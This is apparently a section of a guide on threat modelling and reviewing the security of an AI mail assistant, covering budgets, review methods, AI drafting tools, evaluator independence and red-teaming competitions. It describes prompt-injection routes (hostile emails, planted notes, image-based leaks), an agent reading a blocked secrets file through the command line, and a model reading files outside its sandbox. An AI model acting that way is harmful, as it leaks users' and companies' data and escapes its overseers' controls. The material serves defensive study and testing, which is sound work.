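The $53,200 has to cover all the security work on the assistant, including access controls, logs, testing and repairs, so only part of it can go to threat modelling.

The inputs for a new agent are also guesses, and α is the hardest to guess. If spending works only a tenth as well as assumed, the best amount rises to $100,000. If it works a fortieth as well, the best amount is zero, because even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar. The estimate of the loss, L, matters somewhat less. Multiplying it by ten raises the best amount about three and a half times, to $190,000. The model is therefore better for testing an argument than for setting a budget. For example, a team that wants to spend $300,000 on this assistant should have to explain which inputs it thinks are wrong.

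### Why nobody can analyse every sequence

A complete analysis isn't possible even with a generous budget. If the mail assistant can take its five actions in any order and repeat them, there are 125 (5^3) sequences of three actions and 15,625 (5^6) sequences of six. At ten minutes each, one analyst would need about 21 hours for the sequences of three and 2,600 hours, well over a year of work, for the sequences of six. These figures don't account for the content of the emails, which can vary without limit.

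The team can instead search only short sequences and skip those that can't carry an attack out of the company. Hostile text can come from mail, documents or notes, so the team keeps each sequence in which the assistant reads one of these and later sends mail. That leaves 33 of the 125 three-action sequences, or about five and a half hours of work. The same filter leaves 9,513 six-action sequences, so the team also needs the length limit.

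A three-step search finds entry 2, in which the assistant reads an email, searches for documents and sends them. It can't follow all of entry 11, which takes at least four steps: the assistant reads a hostile email, writes a note, reads the note in a later session and sends mail. The search still finds the last part of that attack if the team treats the notes as possibly hostile text; otherwise, it misses the attack entirely.

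The filter also removes attacks that send no mail. In entry 14, data leaves through an image in the assistant's answer, so the team should count displaying an answer as an exit. A short search is only as good as its list of entrances and exits, so a team should spend time on that list before considering longer sequences.

### Where experts look first

The study of vehicle companies by Tuma and colleagues gives the best evidence on how to ration effort. It compared ordinary STRIDE with a focused method, in which a team ranks the data by importance and then traces only the important data from source to destination. *MATRA* also begins with what the company could lose. The researchers published these counts, and the last column is calculated from them.

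| Company and method | People | Working time | Valid threats | High-priority threats | High-priority threats the other team missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck maker, ordinary STRIDE | 3 | 3 h 50 min | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Truck maker, focused | 4 | 5 h 10 min | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Self-driving developer, ordinary STRIDE | 3 | 7 h | 40 | 6 | 2 |
| Self-driving developer, focused | 3 | 5 h 45 min | 32 | 15 | 11 |

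The truck maker's result is weaker than it looks because the focused team had an extra member and worked 80 minutes longer, so it used almost twice as many person-hours. The self-driving developer's result is more convincing because its focused team found more than twice as many high-priority threats in less time.

Their narrower focus led these teams to miss threats elsewhere. At the truck maker, the focused team missed six threats that the other team found, two of medium priority and four of low priority. It had either skipped those parts of the diagram or decided that the attacks wouldn't work. At the self-driving developer, the focused team missed 18 medium-priority threats, six low-priority ones and two high-priority ones. The two high-priority misses show that ranking the data first can hide a serious threat, even though the method did much better overall.

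The researchers, some of whom had invented the focused method, decided which threats were high priority. They discussed doubtful cases with the companies, but a bias could remain. Shostack also reports from experience that approaches built around a core asset tend to overlook the supporting systems. A team using such an approach on the mail assistant might study the documents carefully but forget the logs that contain extracts from them.

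Teams can also rank threats badly. At the truck maker, where most participants had security training, the researchers agreed with 73% of the priorities that the ordinary STRIDE team assigned. They mostly disagreed where the team had rated a threat too low. At the self-driving developer, whose staff were mostly new to security, the researchers agreed with only 32% of the priorities and lowered half of the ratings. Teams new to security may therefore waste some time on threats they have overrated, and it may be worth rechecking the threats that a trained team rates as medium.

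The beginners found nearly six valid threats an hour, compared with about three for the experts. They spent less time on whether each attack was feasible, a discussion that sometimes kept the experts stuck on a single threat. But a smaller share of the beginners' threats had high priority, and most of their wrong entries were duplicates. A company short of experts could let the developers write the list and have an expert check it, which Tuma and colleagues suggest would cost much less than an expert analysis. Many of the high-priority threats were near trust boundaries, so the mail assistant's team should start with incoming mail and work inwards.

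In *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) studied how experts choose what to pursue when nobody gives them a method. They interviewed 12 people who work on medical device security, most with at least ten years' experience. Each participant reviewed two of three invented devices: an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer. Participants had diagrams and up to 30 minutes per device, and they thought aloud as they worked.

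Few of the experts went through the diagrams in order. In the 24 reviews, they worked part by part in six and connection by connection in one. In another six, they followed one use of the device from start to finish, such as a surgeon's hand movement on its way to the robot. In the remaining 11, they mixed these approaches or had no recognisable order. Half of the experts changed their approach between the two devices. Several started with a defence they knew from earlier work and did not ask what could go wrong.

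The reviews had a common focus on safety. One expert gave less attention to servers that only analysed data, because a failure there wouldn't affect what the robot did to the patient. Another had mixed approaches because formal methods ruled out "rabbit holes I want to go down". Reviewing the mail assistant in the same way would mean following one ordinary job, such as answering a customer's question, from the incoming email through the document search to the reply.

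The study doesn't show that this works better than a checklist. Thompson and colleagues didn't measure how many threats the experts missed, and they saw no one check the finished threat model for gaps. A half-hour exercise gives people little reason to check, although the participants said they work similarly in their jobs.

How much effort a design deserves depends partly on how many people an attack could harm. The US Food and Drug Administration asks medical device manufacturers to consider attacks that could harm many patients at once, but only two of the experts raised this possibility. One described an attacker breaking into an insulin pump maker's cloud storage and altering all users' data. If specialists in a regulated industry rarely consider the number of people affected, an agent's reviewer should ask about it explicitly.

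### An hour, a day or several weeks

Shostack collects threat modelling methods and estimates that they take anywhere from minutes to an hour. The shortest is to ask "What can go wrong?" or "How would you steal money with this?" In another, one person says something reassuring about the design that begins with "fortunately", and a colleague answers with "unfortunately". The card game Elevation of Privilege takes about an hour and uses 84 cards, each with a hint about a threat. The shortest methods give unpredictable results and leave little record. They are mainly useful for showing a team where to look more deeply.

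This table compares three levels of effort for the mail assistant, assuming a person-hour costs $100. The time for the full analysis is the range Scandariato and colleagues estimated for an exhaustive pass through their students' diagrams.

| | One-hour review | One-day workshop | Full analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people for an hour | Four people for six hours | One analyst for 7 to 26 working days |
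| Cost | $300 | $2,400 | $5,600 to $20,800 |
| Work done | Check for the trifecta, ask what can't be undone and follow one hostile email | Draw the diagram, rank the data and check the 33 short sequences | Apply every relevant catalogue entry to every part |
| Likely gaps | Notes, shared accounts and most accidents | Supporting systems and long attacks | Long attacks and anything outside the catalogue |

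The costs fit within the $53,200 from the Gordon-Loeb example, but the longest analysis would use up 39% of it. Analysis helps only by directing money to better defences, which in the model means a higher α. If the workshop raised α by a fifth, the lowest total of spending and expected loss would fall by about $9,400, nearly four times the workshop's cost. The longest analysis would have to raise α by a little over half to pay for itself, so an advocate of it has to argue that it would. Nobody has measured how much either would raise α.

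An hour would be enough for an assistant that only summarises mail for its user, with no notes, no document search and no links or images in its answers. The mail assistant has the full trifecta and can send messages that nobody can recall, so it deserves the workshop. The team could then spend a few days on whatever proved hardest in the workshop, probably the notes and the search account. A full analysis makes more sense for an agent that moves customers' money or controls equipment. Shostack adds that a company may need a slower method simply because a customer or regulator wants records.

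### When to remove a permission instead

Sometimes the easiest way to deal with a permission is to remove it. Clinton gives the example of a team worried that an agent will delete the production database. If the team removes the delete action from the agent's tools, it no longer has to work out every way an email, a mistake or a hidden aim might lead the agent to use it. Removing one of the mail assistant's five actions would also cut the number of six-step sequences from 15,625 to 4,096.

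A team should remove a permission if the work of analysing and defending it, together with the remaining risk, outweighs its value to users. Some permissions have almost no value. If nobody needs the assistant to search salary records, the team can close that folder to the search account in an hour without affecting users.

The notes are a closer case. Suppose the assistant has 50 users and the notes save each of them a minute a week. That is about 38 hours over 46 working weeks, worth $3,800 at the same hourly rate. Three people might need a day to analyse entries 10, 11 and 17, at a cost of $2,400, and a programmer might need two weeks to record each note's source and date, at a cost of $8,000. These costs total $10,400, so keeping the notes would save money overall only from the third year, provided that no attack got through. A team in a hurry could launch without notes and add them once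 users ask.

Sending mail is different. Clinton recommends that an email agent that also reads web results should only write drafts by default, and a similar limit would suit the mail assistant if its users sent few messages. But if each of the 50 users sends 30 messages a day and spends ten seconds checking each draft, the checks take about 958 hours a year, worth $95,800, which is nearly twice the security budget in the example. In that case the team would do better to analyse the permission and narrow it, for instance by requiring a check only when a message goes to a new address or includes text from a confidential document.

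Removal works only if the agent has no other way to get the same result. In November 2025 Willison described an attack on Antigravity, a Google programming tool. Its file-reading tools blocked access to a file of passwords and keys, so the model read it through the command line. The mail assistant has no command line, but a calendar tool would create a similar gap, because an invitation can carry text to an outsider just as an email can.

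## What does a second reviewer add?

A second reviewer can find threats that the first one missed, and the overlap between their lists helps estimate roughly how many threats both missed. In the student study by Scandariato and colleagues, the average team found 36% of the valid threats. If teams missed threats at random, two teams together would find 59%, because the chance of both missing a given threat would be 0.64 × 0.64, or about 41%. A third team would bring the total to 74%. The real gain is probably smaller, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things. However, the researchers found no particular threat that the teams repeatedly overlooked, which suggests that a second list would have included many of the threats missing from the first.

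### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Biologists have a similar problem when they count animals in the wild. They catch some, mark them, let them go and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of the population. Software engineers adapted this method, called capture-recapture, to inspections, in which several people look for defects in the same document (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*). Each inspector's list counts as one catch, and a defect on two lists counts as a recaptured animal.

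For a threat model, let n1 and n2 be the numbers of valid threats on two reviewers' lists, and m the number that are on both. The simplest estimate of the total, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, is n1 × n2 / m. It fails when the lists have nothing in common, because m is then zero. The Chapman form, which appears in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, avoids this problem:

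N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Suppose two security engineers who haven't seen the team's draft each write a list of threats to the mail assistant. One lists 18 valid threats and the other 15, and 9 are on both lists. Together they list 18 + 15 − 9 = 24 distinct threats. The estimated total is 19 × 16 / 10 − 1 = 29.4, so there are probably about five threats that neither engineer listed.

The reasoning is the same as with the animals. The second engineer found 9 of the first engineer's 18 threats, or half. If the second engineer also found half of all the other threats, the 15 threats on the second engineer's list are half of the total, which is about 30. The Chapman form lowers this estimate slightly.

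The answer depends heavily on the overlap, as this table shows for lists of the same length.

| Threats on both lists | Distinct threats | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27 | 42 | 15 |
| 9 | 24 | 29 | 5 |
| 12 | 21 | 22 | 1 |

Chance alone could easily change the overlap by a threat or two. The usual standard error formula gives 3.9 for the middle row, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 37, even if the method's assumptions held.

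Somebody also has to decide which threats on the two lists are the same. One engineer might describe entry 14 as "an image in the answer leaks document text" and the other as "the answer screen makes requests to outside servers". If the team failed to match two such pairs, m would fall from 9 to 7 and the estimate of unseen threats would rise from 5 to 11. In the inspections that Briand and colleagues studied, two people merged the lists before anyone counted the overlap.

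Invalid threats similarly inflate the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused"* shows that if one list were complete and correct but only 80% of the other list's entries were valid, the estimate would be 25% too high (1/0.8 = 1.25). The reviewers should therefore strike out invalid entries before calculating the estimate.

### Why the estimate is often too low

The Lincoln-Petersen and Chapman formulas allow one reviewer to be better than the other, but they assume that all threats are equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. A shared checklist violates these assumptions because it makes some threats easy for both reviewers and leaves the rest hard for both.

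Suppose the mail assistant has 40 valid threats, and both engineers learned threat modelling from a checklist that covers 20 of them. Each engineer finds 80% of the threats on the checklist and 10% of the others, or 18 in all. On average, both will find about 13 of the same threats, nearly all of them from the checklist. Together they will have 23 distinct threats. The Chapman form will give a total of about 25, so they will conclude that they have missed two threats when they have missed 17.

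Reviewers with the same training can miss the same threats. For example, two reviewers who learned only from a 2006 catalogue could agree on nearly everything and both miss indirect prompt injection.

The estimate can also be too high. This will happen if one engineer studies only the mail and the other only the documents, because they will find few of the same threats. It makes sense to choose reviewers with different specialities, since they will probably find more threats between them, but their overlap will then be a less reliable guide to how many threats they both missed.

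Briand and colleagues tested how much such problems matter in practice. Software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected four requirements documents, each in two versions. The documents had between 15 and 29 known defects. These were mistakes that people had made while writing the documents or had discovered later in development, and the experimenters had put them back in. Six to eight people inspected each version, working alone. The researchers formed every possible group of two or more inspectors and compared the estimates with the true number of defects.

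For pairs of reviewers, an estimator with the same assumptions as the Lincoln-Petersen formula had a median error of −45%. If the estimate of 29 threats for the mail assistant were 45% too low, the true total would be about 53, and the engineers would have missed 29 threats instead of five.

Dividing every estimate by 0.55 would not reliably correct for this. Briand and colleagues tried such corrections, and for pairs the corrected estimates varied too much to be useful. The corrections raised the estimate too little for documents where it was far too low, and too much where it was nearly right. The researchers considered none of the methods accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more experienced inspectors, they recommend a "jackknife" estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Its simplest form takes the number of distinct defects found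 and adds (k − 1)/k times the number that only one of the k inspectors found. If four reviewers listed 30 distinct threats, 12 of which were on one list only, the estimate would be 30 + 9 = 39.

Other studies mostly agree that the estimates tend to be low. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also attribute underestimates to assumptions that software inspections don't fully meet. But in a later experiment by Runeson and Wohlin, the estimates were too high for some short programs in which inspectors had already found nearly all the defects. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* reports that estimates for requirements documents from a student project were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

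An inaccurate estimate can still help a team decide whether to look again. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* found its estimates useful for this. El Emam and Laitenberger (2001) found the same in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*, where they simulated inspections of program code by two people. The best estimator led to fairly accurate decisions about whether to inspect the code again, and these were better than never reinspecting. However, simulated inspectors behave as programmed, and there is little experience with real projects. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues found many evaluations of the method and a need for reports of its use.

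No study seems to have tested the method on threat models of AI agents. The mail assistant's team can reasonably treat an estimate of five unseen threats as a reason to keep looking, but an estimate of zero would be much weaker evidence that the list is complete, especially if both reviewers used the same checklist.

### How to run the review

There is also little research on how people should review each other's threat models, so the advice here relies on software inspection and on the mistakes that experiments have found in threat models.

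The reviewer should list threats before seeing the team's draft. The team can provide the diagram, a description of the assistant and the record of who can put text into each source, but not its own list. A draft draws attention to the threats it covers, but the reviewer's main job is to find the ones it misses. In one of the first uses of capture-recapture for software, by Eick and colleagues, inspectors also searched on their own before they met. The team should count the overlap before any discussion, because people who talk first will produce lists that agree.

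For reviewers who have time only to read the finished draft, the team could remove four sound entries from their copy, such as those on planted notes and on images that leak data. A reviewer who notices only one of the four gaps has probably missed real omissions too, though four entries are a small test. The team should tell reviewers afterwards which entries it removed.

Once the lists are merged, the reviewer should question the draft's assumptions as well as its entries. The mail assistant's team misplaced its trust in the notes, and it also assumed too much about the provider of its rented model. It drew a trust boundary between the assistant and the model, but none of its 18 entries covers what happens to text that crosses it. Every call sends the provider extracts from confidential mail and documents. A reviewer who asked how long the provider keeps that text, and who can read it there,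 would find a threat unrelated to prompt injection.

People outside the design team are more likely to question its assumptions, because the designers chose them and have little reason to notice them. The person who runs the company's mail server may know how often outsiders get past its checks, and a privacy lawyer would probably ask about the provider straight away. Reviewers from outside the team will also suggest threats that can't happen, because they don't know the system. Someone from the team should be available to answer factual questions, but shouldn't have the final say on which threats to drop.

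The rule for dropping threats has a large effect on the final list. The unaided students in the pilot by Mbaka and Tuma rejected 26% of the real threats and accepted 31% of the bogus ones. Suppose two reviewers make errors at these rates, independently of each other. If either reviewer can drop a threat alone, they will keep 55% of the real threats and 10% of the bogus ones. If both must agree to drop it, they will keep 93% of the real threats and 52% of the bogus ones.

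The second rule suits a first review better because the team can remove a bogus threat later but may never recover a real one it rejected. Either rule is safer if the team records each rejected threat and the reason, and the reviewer should read that record. For entry 3, on rewriting documents, the reviewer can check the service account's permissions instead of accepting the team's description of them.

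A reviewer's comments also need enough detail for the team to act on. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues suggest in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* that a useful threat description identifies the flaw in the design, proposes a remedy, argues why the threat matters, and fits the particular system. Instead of "Consider data leakage", which does none of this, a reviewer could write "The provider may keep the text of confidential mail, so ask for a contract that limits how long", which does most of it.

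### What Shostack asked about Google's agents

Shostack published a review of this kind, *Google's approach to AI Agents*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. It covers a 17-page paper by Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive on how Google secures agents. Shostack treats the paper as a general threat model that developers can fill in with the threats to their own systems, although the paper isn't labelled as one.

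Much of the review is favourable. Google's paper has clear diagrams and names two main concerns, harmful or unintended actions and leaks of sensitive data. It also explains that ordinary software restrictions aren't enough because they can't take account of context and may make an agent less useful, and that the model's own judgement isn't enough because attackers can manipulate it. Shostack jokes about how obvious it is that agents' powers must have limits, which is one of Google's principles, but then points out that nobody seems to have said this about the Model Context Protocol.

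One of Shostack's criticisms is that the paper should state more clearly which tasks are Google's and which are its customers'. The paper ends with a section on checking an agent's security. Shostack thinks most of it describes tasks for customers, but it then mentions outside researchers who work through Google's own bug bounty programme. A customer could easily assume that Google does a test that Google expects the customer to do.

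The mail assistant's team has the same problem with its rented model. Entry 13 covers an update that changes the assistant's behaviour. If the provider and the company each expect the other to test new versions, nobody will test them. The entry should name the person who runs the tests.

Shostack also questions how the paper uses "alignment", which it defines as an agent's actions reasonably matching what the user wants. If the travel company Expedia uses Google's Gemini model to buy someone a ticket, the traveller, Expedia and Google may all want different things. Google DeepMind has elsewhere defined alignment in terms of human values and society's goals, and misalignment in terms of harm the developer didn't intend. Shostack asks which of these meanings applies in the paper.

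How a threat model defines correct behaviour affects what counts as a threat. Suppose an employee who is about to leave asks the mail assistant to send the customer list to a private address. If the assistant complied, it would be doing what its user wants but harming the company that runs it. If the threat model defines correct behaviour as obeying the user, this case isn't a threat. The mail assistant's draft threat model has no entry for it, although it has several for outsiders who want the same documents.

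Both criticisms come from reading the paper as a customer would, which is hard for the people who wrote it, and neither adds an attack to Google's list. Shostack had only the published paper, and a reader with only that can question a company's description of its defences but can't check whether they work.

### AI tools as drafters

A language model can produce a second list of threats in minutes. The most encouraging results come from Adamov and colleagues, who ran their own tool, ThreMoLIA, on the same deliberately flawed applications as Microsoft's tool. ThreMoLIA gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a diagram and description of a system, along with material from published threat lists, including several for AI.

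ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the 63 known flaws in VulnBank, the test banking application, when it had only the data-flow diagram. It covered 54 with some of the project's documentation and 52 with more, so extra documents didn't always help. The merged results of those last two configurations covered 58, or 92%. The best ThreMoLIA configurations covered all ten flaws in the AI feature, while Microsoft's tool covered none of those ten and 35 flaws overall.

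Adamov and colleagues did not count false positives. They reasonably argue that a threat may be valid even if it matches no flaw in the application, and they rely on a language model to remove made-up ones. But a tool that listed hundreds of irrelevant threats could score as well as a more selective one, and somebody would have to read them all. GPT-5 may also have seen the applications during training. The researchers renamed both applications to reduce this risk, but a model could still recognise a familiar design.

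The merged runs also show that capture-recapture can underestimate the total when both lists come from the same source. If merging simply pooled the runs, which covered 54 and 52 flaws, then 48 flaws were in both. The Chapman form then estimates a total of 55 × 53 / 49 − 1, or about 58.5. Someone who didn't know the true number would conclude that the 58 flaws already covered were practically all of them, but five remained. The two runs used the same model and the same threat lists, so they tended to miss the same flaws.

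A company can also use applications like VulnBank to test its own reviewers. The reviewers write threats from the diagrams and descriptions, then compare them with the known flaws to measure how complete their list is. An expert must still judge whether a threat matches a flaw, and reviewers who score well on a banking application may not score well on an assistant with memory. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, an objection that Briand and colleagues report from earlier work on planting errors in software.

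AI tools do less well when measured against human experts. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared six tools with people on two systems that use biometric authentication, such as face recognition. The tools' 56 threat models were checked against four baselines representing the work of novices and experts. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on the threats that experts had found.

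The researchers had so many threat models to compare that they used software that matches descriptions by similarity of meaning. The software could pair two threats that sound alike but need different remedies, or fail to pair two descriptions of the same attack. Scoring the tools against a human baseline also gives them no credit for valid threats that the people missed. These problems make the exact scores uncertain, but they don't obviously explain why the tools did worst on expert threats.

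In *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, Zelenskiy and Sadovykh (2025) tested a single agent and a pair of agents working together on a larger collection of 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, about 31 per system. The agents produced threat models quickly and found some plausible threats that weren't on the reference lists, but their work was less thorough and reliable than the experts'.

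Examples collected by Verreydt and colleagues suggest that AI drafts can be generic or wrong. In an exercise about a face-recognition login, ChatGPT warned that attackers might try many different "feature vectors", the numbers that represent a face, and recommended limiting the number of attempts. The researchers call this mindless repetition of common security knowledge. Another tool, STRIDE-GPT, listed "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, although that is a defence. But AI tools can also be specific. In another of the researchers' examples, an attacker fools the face recognition with a good photograph or video of the user, which is much more helpful than the traditional entry "User can be spoofed".

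For the mail assistant, an AI draft is therefore most useful as an extra list after the team has written its own. It may add threats from catalogues the team doesn't know. The team should check each entry against the design and shouldn't assume a threat is ruled out because the model didn't list it.

### AI tools as reviewers

Checking threats is a different job from listing them, and the evidence on AI help with checking is limited. In the pilot by Mbaka and Tuma, students had a diagram, access to GPT-3.5 Turbo, both, or neither.

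| Help available | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| AI advice | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and AI advice | 8.1 | 7.4 |

Students with only AI advice accepted two more real threats than students with no help, but also 1.6 more bogus ones. The advice seems to have made them more willing to accept threats in general, but hardly better at telling real ones from bogus ones. Students with both the diagram and the advice accepted bogus threats almost as often as real ones.

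The groups had only about ten students each, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Most of the students with AI advice knew little about security. Everyone in that group took the first advice the model gave, which may explain why they accepted so many bogus threats. Mbaka and Tuma planned a larger experiment with professionals, who may question the model's advice more.

A model that reviews its own output, or that of a closely related model, may also have the same gaps as the drafter, so it is likely to miss the threats that the drafter missed. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that models acting as judges tend to be lenient and to favour their own work. If the mail assistant's model drafts the threat model and underestimates what a planted note can do, approval from a second copy of that model won't reveal the mistake.

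Leo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services faced this problem when they evaluated ThreatForest, a system that reads a program's code and generates threats, attack paths and remedies. They had a panel of language models score the results, added a further check that could only lower the scores, and compared the scores across different models. Human experts also reviewed results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the threats, attack paths and remedies scored between 0.63 and 0.68.

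The extra step addresses leniency, and the researchers found that their panel was stricter than a single judge. However, the step can't add a threat that all the models overlooked. The panel's members agreed closely with one another, scoring 0.93 on one measure, but judges can also agree this closely when they share a mistake.

ThreatForest also pauses for a human expert to review the model's list of threats. The expert judges whether the threats make sense, whether their priorities are right, which are false and which are missing. But the expert has already seen the model's list when looking for missing threats. The check would be more independent if the expert first wrote a short list without seeing the model's.

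Using a model from a different developer for the review should reduce the overlap in mistakes but won't eliminate it, because developers train their models on much of the same public text, including the same security checklists. The team has another reason to use a different model or a person for entry 18, in which the mail assistant's model itself works against the company. A model with that aim could leave the entry out or play it down.

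Developers have released much stronger models since these studies were done. Mbaka and Tuma used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Zelenskiy and Sadovykh used o1, o3 and a version of Anthropic's Sonnet, and Adamov and colleagues used GPT-5. Mollaeefar and colleagues found that the differences between tools depended about as much on the underlying model's reasoning ability as on how the tool prompted it, so current models probably write better threat models than the ones tested. Better models would help with drafting more than with independence, since two copies of the same model still have the same training.

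### What makes an outside reviewer independent

A reviewer can have different training from the team and still be unable to report bad news. AI companies now face this problem with the outside organisations that examine their models. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including knowing how an evaluation can go wrong. It says they also need independence, so they shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

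Under the agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. These terms appear in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

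An earlier METR review shows what this kind of access can add. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the same report, in which the company was less certain, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A reviewer with only the public report couldn't have made that comparison. But Brinsa complains that the public got METR's conclusion without the evidence, so outsiders still had to take much of it on trust.

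A month before the October announcement, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges compares this with accounting, where living with or dating the people being audited would normally count as a conflict of interest. SE Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

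The right to publish answers part of this criticism, because a company that blocks an unfavourable report will at least attract attention. It doesn't help if the company ends the reviewers' access before there is anything to report. It also doesn't remove the social ties, which could make reviewers reluctant to criticise the company and lead them to share its assumptions. But people with no connection to the field may lack the expertise to find anything. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

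Funding is another unsolved problem, because an evaluator that hopes for more business from the company it examines has a reason to be lenient, even if it owns no shares in that company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

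The mail assistant needs a much smaller review, but the same principles apply. The reviewer shouldn't report to the executive who wants the assistant launched, or be a consultant who hopes to win the contract to run it. If the company hires someone from outside, it can fix the fee before the work starts, agree on what the report must leave out, and have the report sent straight to whoever approves the launch. The reviewer also needs to see the service account's real permissions and the contract with the model's provider. With only the team's diagram, even a reviewer with no ties to the company would have to take the team's word that the document search has no write access.

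## What can red-teaming show about a threat model?

A red team attacks a system on its makers' behalf to find out what fails. To check whether the mail assistant's document search is read-only, a red-teamer can try to get a document changed, where a reviewer might ask to see the search's permissions. Each successful attack either matches an entry in the list of threats or shows that one is missing.

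### Tracing a finding back to the list

To trace a successful attack, the team writes down the attack's path from source to harm and looks for an entry in the threat model with the same path. This search has three likely results, shown here with invented findings about the mail assistant.

| What the threat model has | Finding | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| No such entry | A tester posing as a customer openly asks for next year's price list, and the assistant finds it and sends it. | Add the entry and look for others that the same gap hid. |
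| An entry with too low a rating | The team rated entry 14 as minor because it thought users had to click a link, but an image carries document text out as soon as the answer appears. | Raise the rating and recheck other entries rated for the same reason. |
| An entry whose control failed | The assistant may write only to the user's contacts, but the mail server adds everyone who writes in to the contacts. | Repair the control and retest every entry that relies on it. |

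No entry in the threat model covers a stranger who simply asks for the price list. Entry 2 covers hidden instructions, entry 5 covers accidents and entry 12 covers colleagues. The team had assumed that hostile emails contain hidden instructions, and correcting that assumption should help the team find more entries, such as a stranger who asks when the head of finance will be away.

Anthropic reports a real omission of this kind in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. An outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, behavior that Anthropic's internal evaluations had missed. The partner then found that an older model had used the same exploit. Anthropic has since added measures of sandbox escape to its automated audit.

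If red-teamers succeed with an attack that the threat model rated low, they have shown that the attack can work. But the rating also depends on how much harm the attack would do and how many people would try it. If an expert needed 500 tries to get a trivial result, the low rating may be right.

Besides finding failed controls against threats the team had listed, red-teaming can show that the team's diagram of the system is wrong. Another part of Anthropic's system card describes a classifier that hands some hacking-related requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A company that rented Fable 5.1 would probably have left the older model out of its diagram. In one test of coding agents, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and every successful attack came through it, while none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. The classifier may have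 diverted the most dangerous attacks, so this doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them all.

A finding may also match a threat that the team discarded. In that case the recorded reason was wrong or is no longer true.

Tracing requires a record of every step the agent took. Researchers at NVIDIA and Lakera AI saved the inputs, outputs and tool use of each run of a research assistant for *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, 10,796 files in all. Without such records, the mail assistant's team might see that a document leaked but not whether the instruction came from an email or an old note.

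### What the large competitions tested

Public competitions provide many of the figures on how often attacks on agents succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. Gray Swan, a security company, hosted it, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every target.

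Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, and attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7%. A team that tested the mail assistant only by typing hostile requests would therefore miss the more dangerous route. The overall success rate was 12.7% of sessions but only about 3.4% of attempts, because a session can include several attempts, so success rates are comparable only when they are measured per session or per attempt in both cases.

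*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with newer models. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

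In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing email makes a mail assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Excluding attacks that the user could notice from the final answer makes the success rates too low for some purposes, because an attack that makes the mail assistant send salary figures to a stranger does harm even if the user notices afterwards.

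The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. So if the mail assistant's company switches to a cheaper, weaker model, it should expect attacks that worked on the old model to work on the new one too.

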